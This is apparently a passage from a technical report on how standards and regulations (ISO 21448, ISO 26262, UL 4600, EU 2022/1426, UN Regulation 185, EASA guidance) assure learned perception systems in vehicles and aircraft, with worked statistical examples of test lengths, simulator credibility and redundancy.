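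Developers have to search for unknown hazards, for example through long test drives or randomly generated scenarios. SMIRK's construction worker was an unknown hazard until the developers ran the system on the verification data. After that, they could have deliberately tested other work clothes.

Finding such cases does not show how much risk remains, so ISO 21448 also uses a statistical target. Engineers choose an acceptable rate of harm and work back to an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour:

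acceptable rate of behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (exposure × failure to avoid × severity)

The three quantities in brackets are probabilities. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one serious injury from ghost braking in 100 million hours of driving. Another car is following closely in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 1% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The manufacturer can then accept ghost braking once in 5,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about 15,000 hours of driving without ghost braking, compared with 300 million hours to test the injury rate directly.

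The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. If following drivers fail to avoid a collision in 30% of cases, the test has to last 45,000 hours. ISO 21448 describes principles for choosing the acceptable rate of harm, such as comparison with human drivers, but does not specify a rate.

### Evidence for a learned component

ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, is poorly suited to learned detectors. Hoss and colleagues explain that it implicitly assumes developers can specify everything the system does, which they cannot do for perception.

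ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses this gap. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. The specification calls for a data set to have its own requirements, checks and maintenance, much like a physical component. Developers then connect the data, tests and remaining weaknesses in an assurance argument, as they do in AMLAS. The specification sets no minimum recall or number of test images.

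UL 4600, a voluntary US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is mainly a guide to writing and reviewing a safety case. It lists the topics the case must cover and common mistakes to look for. In the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a claim of acceptable perception performance needed at least false-negative and false-positive rates, so reporting only mAP would not have been enough. The standard sets no maximum for either rate. An independent assessor reviews the argument, and developers must keep checking after deployment whether its claims still hold.

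Newer guidance covers the complete driving system. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists ISO/TS 5083, published in May 2025, as current. According to BSI, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a separate framework for choosing test scenarios, but that framework applies only to limited-access highways, so it is little help with pedestrian crossings.

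### A simulator that wrongly passes a detector

Part 8 of ISO 26262, in its 2018 edition, contains a method for deciding how much evidence a software tool needs. Suppose a simulator draws pedestrians at night with too much contrast. The detector finds them all in simulation but would miss some on the road. Engineers would assess the simulator as follows:

1. They determine its tool impact. A tool has an impact if its malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. This simulator could hide a dangerous weakness, so it does.
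2. They estimate how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's error. The standard has three levels, for high, medium and low confidence.
3. They combine the two into a tool confidence level (TCL). TCL1 requires no qualification of the tool, and TCL3 requires the most.

The level depends on how the developers use the simulator as well as on the simulator itself.

| Use of the simulated results | Confidence that someone will notice a false pass | Level |
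|---|---|---|
| The team repeats every scenario on a track | High | TCL1 |
| The team repeats a sample | Medium | TCL2 |
| The team relies on simulation alone | Low | TCL3 |

These classifications are judgements, because the standard does not define "high" or "medium" by a detection rate. A calculation can support them. If the contrast error produces false passes in 2% of scenarios, a random sample of 50 track tests has a 64% chance of including at least one of those scenarios. The team needs 149 tests for a 95% chance.

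To qualify a tool, developers can cite experience from earlier use, assess how the vendor developed it, validate the tool directly, or show that the vendor followed a safety standard. For TCL3 and the two highest risk classes, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends the last two.

The method was designed to address malfunctions, but a simulator can produce misleading results without malfunctioning. If its specification calls for a simple lens model and the software implements that model correctly, an audit of the vendor may find nothing wrong, yet the images could still be too easy for the detector. Only a comparison with real images would reveal this, so regulators have added a separate credibility assessment for simulation.

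### Credibility assessment in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, including shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers who use simulation have to document its credibility. The following example applies the steps to an invented shuttle that must detect pedestrians at night.

The manufacturer first states what the simulator is for, which conditions it covers and what it leaves out. The shuttle's simulator might cover dry, unlit roads at up to 40 km/h but exclude rain, because its camera model has no water on the lens. A simulated success in rain would then fall outside the permitted use. The manufacturer must also consider how severely people could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how much the results influence the vehicle's design. This step derives from ISO 26262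 and determines whether the simulator needs a full assessment.

Engineers then check the software itself by looking for coding faults, estimating numerical errors and varying the inputs to find out which ones matter. If a 10% change in headlight brightness moves the detection distance by 6 metres, while a change in tree colour moves it by 20 centimetres, they need to measure headlight brightness carefully. Models with random elements must allow exact reruns, and the manufacturer must report how much their results vary.

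To show that a simulator is accurate, the manufacturer compares its results with real-world results. The regulation suggests metrics for this, including detection rate and the moment of braking. The manufacturer can validate the camera model, the complete sensor system or the whole vehicle, in scenarios that cover as much of the simulator's intended use as possible. The regulation refers to a "correlation threshold" but gives no value, so the manufacturer sets the threshold and justifies it for the purpose of the test.

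Correlation can be a poor metric for comparing simulation with track tests. Suppose the shuttle detects three pedestrians at 50, 60 and 70 metres in simulation, but at 40, 50 and 60 metres on a track. The correlation is perfect, although the shuttle gets 10 metres closer to each pedestrian on the track before detecting them. A limit on the difference in metres would reveal the problem.

The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, and calculates how it affects the result. Suppose headlights, clothing and lens blur contribute standard uncertainties of 6, 4 and 3 metres to the detection distance. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(6² + 4² + 3²), or 7.8 metres. The shuttle needs to detect a pedestrian at 45 metres and does so at 60 in simulation. With a margin of twice the uncertainty, the manufacturer can rely on only about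 44 metres, so the shuttle falls short of the requirement. The regulation requires suitable margins but does not specify their size.

The people who validate and use the simulator must be competent, and the manufacturer demonstrates this through its training records and a quality system such as ISO 9001. The text is unclear about who makes the final decision on competence. It states that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on competence "with that of the manufacturer", which literally means that the authority must judge for itself. But the same paragraph bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, which suggests that the authority should normally defer to the manufacturer.

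All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must keep up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The manufacturer must also store every simulator version that produced approval data and be able to trace each result to its version. The authority must assess the documents and may run its own physical tests, but it does not have to repeat the comparison.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has added an appendix of technical guidance on these assessments to its interpretation of the regulation.

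### Physical tests that simulation cannot replace

Under the same regulation, approval may not rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the vehicle's ODD. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h. The vehicle must also not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The authority chooses combinations of speed, target and position that must provide "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation gives no formula for sufficiency. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions.

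The regulation suggests an indicative overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but allows manufacturers to justify a different criterion. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The figure also does not specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss, so developers still need a calculation like that of Salay and colleagues to connect crashes with missed detections.

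In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the credibility assessment. The European Commission wants to allow an unlimited number of these parking systems, whereas the small-series scheme for driverless vehicles limits registrations to 1,500 per type each year.

The parking tests define the obstacle's position more precisely than the obstacle itself. One position is within a metre of the point where a downward ramp reaches its constant slope, where a camera may detect the obstacle late. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A detector that cannot find a small child could therefore be tested with an easier object than one that can. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass and fail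 criteria and may add test conditions, but the outcome depends on how strictly it uses these powers.

### The United Nations rules adopted in 2026

*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, approved a common framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The framework consists of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The latter also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, and takes effect there only through national law.

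Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both instruments rely on a safety case. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this with a single "bright-line" performance limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

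Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes UN requirements to demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests as well as simulators. This is sensible because a dummy with an unrealistic radar signature can mislead a tester as badly as a poor camera model in a simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late amendment proposing that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance contains an annex on simulation credibility with almost the same title as the EU's.

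Companies that sell test software have described the rules in stronger terms. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London writes for the simulator maker rFpro that simulation has moved from "nice to have" to a legal requirement. UN News (2026) makes a more limited claim, that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, calls Regulation 185 the first global regulation to require coverage evidence for certification. A requirement to provide coverage evidence is different from a requirement to reach a set percentage of coverage.

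The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. An explanatory proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose scenarios from the manufacturer's safety claims, the system description and the ODD, including conditions at or beyond the ODD's boundary. They could run these tests in simulation if the scenario is within the simulator's scope. If they used the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could affect both the manufacturer's result and the confirmation. Physical tests, or a simulator from another source, would provide a more independent check.

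Some definitions that affect coverage were still open after the June vote. The organisation Sentient Futures had proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to July. The answer could change which missed objects count as safety failures. The official guidance on interpreting the rules was also unfinished, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

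### What aviation requires of a learned function

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper gives guidance for systems that assist people or work with them, and it covers the assurance of data, learning and implementation separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications.

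Applicants first define the operating conditions of the learned component, including the ranges of its inputs. They must then show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions, correctly labelled, and traceable to their source. The test data must be independent of the data used to train or choose the model. EASA sets no general minimum number of images.

It also expects applicants to quantify generalisation, meaning how far performance on new inputs may fall below measured performance. For a finished network and n independent test images, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) states with confidence 1 − α that

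true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. Like the bounds for missed stop signs, it applies only to new images taken under the same conditions as the test images.

A bound based on the training images is much weaker, because training selects one network from a huge number of possible networks. The simplest version adds the logarithm of that number to ln(1/α). A network the size of SMIRK's has 7.5 million parameters, and if each is a 32-bit number, the logarithm is about 166 million. Even with a million independent training images, the added term would exceed 900 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. More refined methods give tighter bounds, but for large networks an independent test set is usually more practical evidence.

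The aviation guidance gives more attention to moving the model onto the aircraft's computer than most road-vehicle documents do. Applicants have to identify how the training environment differs from the target platform, show that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's required properties, and then verify the converted model on the target. A developer who stored the weights at lower precision would therefore have to examine that step explicitly as well as test the final system.

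Numerical limits come from the aircraft's safety assessment. For large aeroplanes, a failure with "major" effects may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output caused such a failure, the network could make only about 3 errors in 10 billion images. No realistic image test can demonstrate an error rate that low, so designers have to use other parts of the system to limit the consequences of individual errors.

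### A certification study of runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to fit a learned vision function into the existing rules for aircraft software. Their network finds and reads airport signs in camera images. The main software standard, DO-178C, assigns an assurance level from A to E according to the harm a failure could cause. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level C, for failures with major effects, has 62.

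At level D, developers mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. They do not have to trace those requirements to individual pieces of code or measure how much code the tests execute. The researchers concluded that a learned sign reader could meet the level D objectives, given certain assumptions about how developers train and implement the network.

Level C is harder because it adds detailed low-level requirements and statement coverage, which means that the tests must execute every program statement. For a neural network, statement coverage is easy to achieve but uninformative, like the code coverage that Pei and colleagues criticised. The low-level requirements are hard to write because nobody can explain what each of a million weights should be.

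In 2023, the researchers proposed a redundant architecture of two dissimilar networks, combined with additional controls on the data. Aviation guidance allows two sufficiently independent level D components to perform a level C function together, so neither network has to meet all the level C objectives alone.

Suppose, for example, that each network misreads 1 sign in 100, their errors are independent, and two wrong readings agree with each other in 1 case in 10. If the system displays a reading only when both networks agree, it displays a wrong one for 1 sign in 100,000 and nothing for about 2% of signs. The pilot misses some readings but rarely sees a wrong one, and a wrong reading is often more dangerous than a missing one.

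As with the two obstacle detectors on a driverless train, the result holds only if the two networks make errors independently. If instead both give the same wrong reading of a worn sign in 1 case in 1,000, the rate of wrong readings is about 100 times higher. How often the networks agree on a wrong answer would therefore be more informative than how many objectives the pair meets. The study was a research demonstration, and no aviation authority approved the system for use on that basis.

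### Numbers, justifications and judges

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it quantifies | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Method for deriving test length, but no acceptable risk | Manufacturer and its assessors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | No general limit for accuracy or data | Manufacturer and its assessors |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Miss and false-detection rates required, but no limits | Independent assessor |
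| ISO 26262 part 8 | 2018 edition | Three levels of tool confidence, but no error rate | Manufacturer and its assessors |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force, amended March 2026 | Some track-test values and an indicative death rate, but no limit on simulator error | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period open until January 2027 | No single performance limit | Approval authority |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, 2024 | No general limit for data or generalisation | EASA |

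An approval authority reviews evidence that the manufacturer largely designed. In the EU credibility assessment, the manufacturer chooses the metric, the threshold and most of the scenarios, then shows that its own team is competent. The authority can reject any of these choices, but it needs people who understand camera models and statistics well enough to find the weak choices.

A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would move further towards judging the organisation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would regulate artificial intelligence in vehicles through audited processes for data, verification, updates and monitoring, without requiring AI tests for individual products or a new approval for every model update. Even if an audit establishes that a company reruns its tests after retraining, it cannot show whether the new detector has started to miss people in a certain kind of clothing. The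 proposal would therefore work only if the audited process included a test for this and somebody checked the results.

### Should regulators set the threshold?

For simulators, there is a strong case for requiring developers to justify a threshold rather than fixing one in a standard. The comparison by Lindström and colleagues showed that a simulator can be adequate for one detector and inadequate for another, so no single limit on image quality would suit both. The required accuracy also depends on use. An error of 2 metres in detection distance may be harmless on an empty motorway with a long view but serious in a car park.

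Kidd and Spivey warned that fixed tests may also encourage manufacturers to optimise for those tests. In its comments on the draft UN rules, AAMVA (2026), the association of US vehicle administrators, supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Prescriptive limits can also become outdated quickly when technology changes.

The objection to words such as "sufficient" is that they let weak evidence pass. The British Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) uses terms such as "appropriate" in its guidance and expects users to justify their interpretation. That works if a critical reader examines the justification. SMIRK's team gave no justification when they recorded a pass against a looser limit than their own requirement. Manufacturers could also apply to the least demanding authority in the EU, because an approval in one EU country is generally valid in the others.

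A numerical limit in a rule makes failure harder to excuse. FMVSS 127, the US braking rule, forbids any contact with the test dummy. Although NHTSA has proposed delaying the rule, this limit lets the public see exactly what some recent cars failed to do. A manufacturer free to choose its own limit might have called the same performance acceptable.

Regulators could require manufacturers to declare their limits before the final comparison, use a common confidence level, and report how often the detector misses an object in reality that it finds in simulation. The permitted rate of these disagreements could still depend on the vehicle and its ODD, so regulators would not need a universal threshold. For instance, a manufacturer might permit a rate of 1% and find no disagreements in 100 independent pairs of real and simulated tests. The 95% upper confidence bound would be about 3%, so the result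 would not show that the simulator meets the declared limit. The manufacturer would need about 300 pairs without a disagreement to support its claim.
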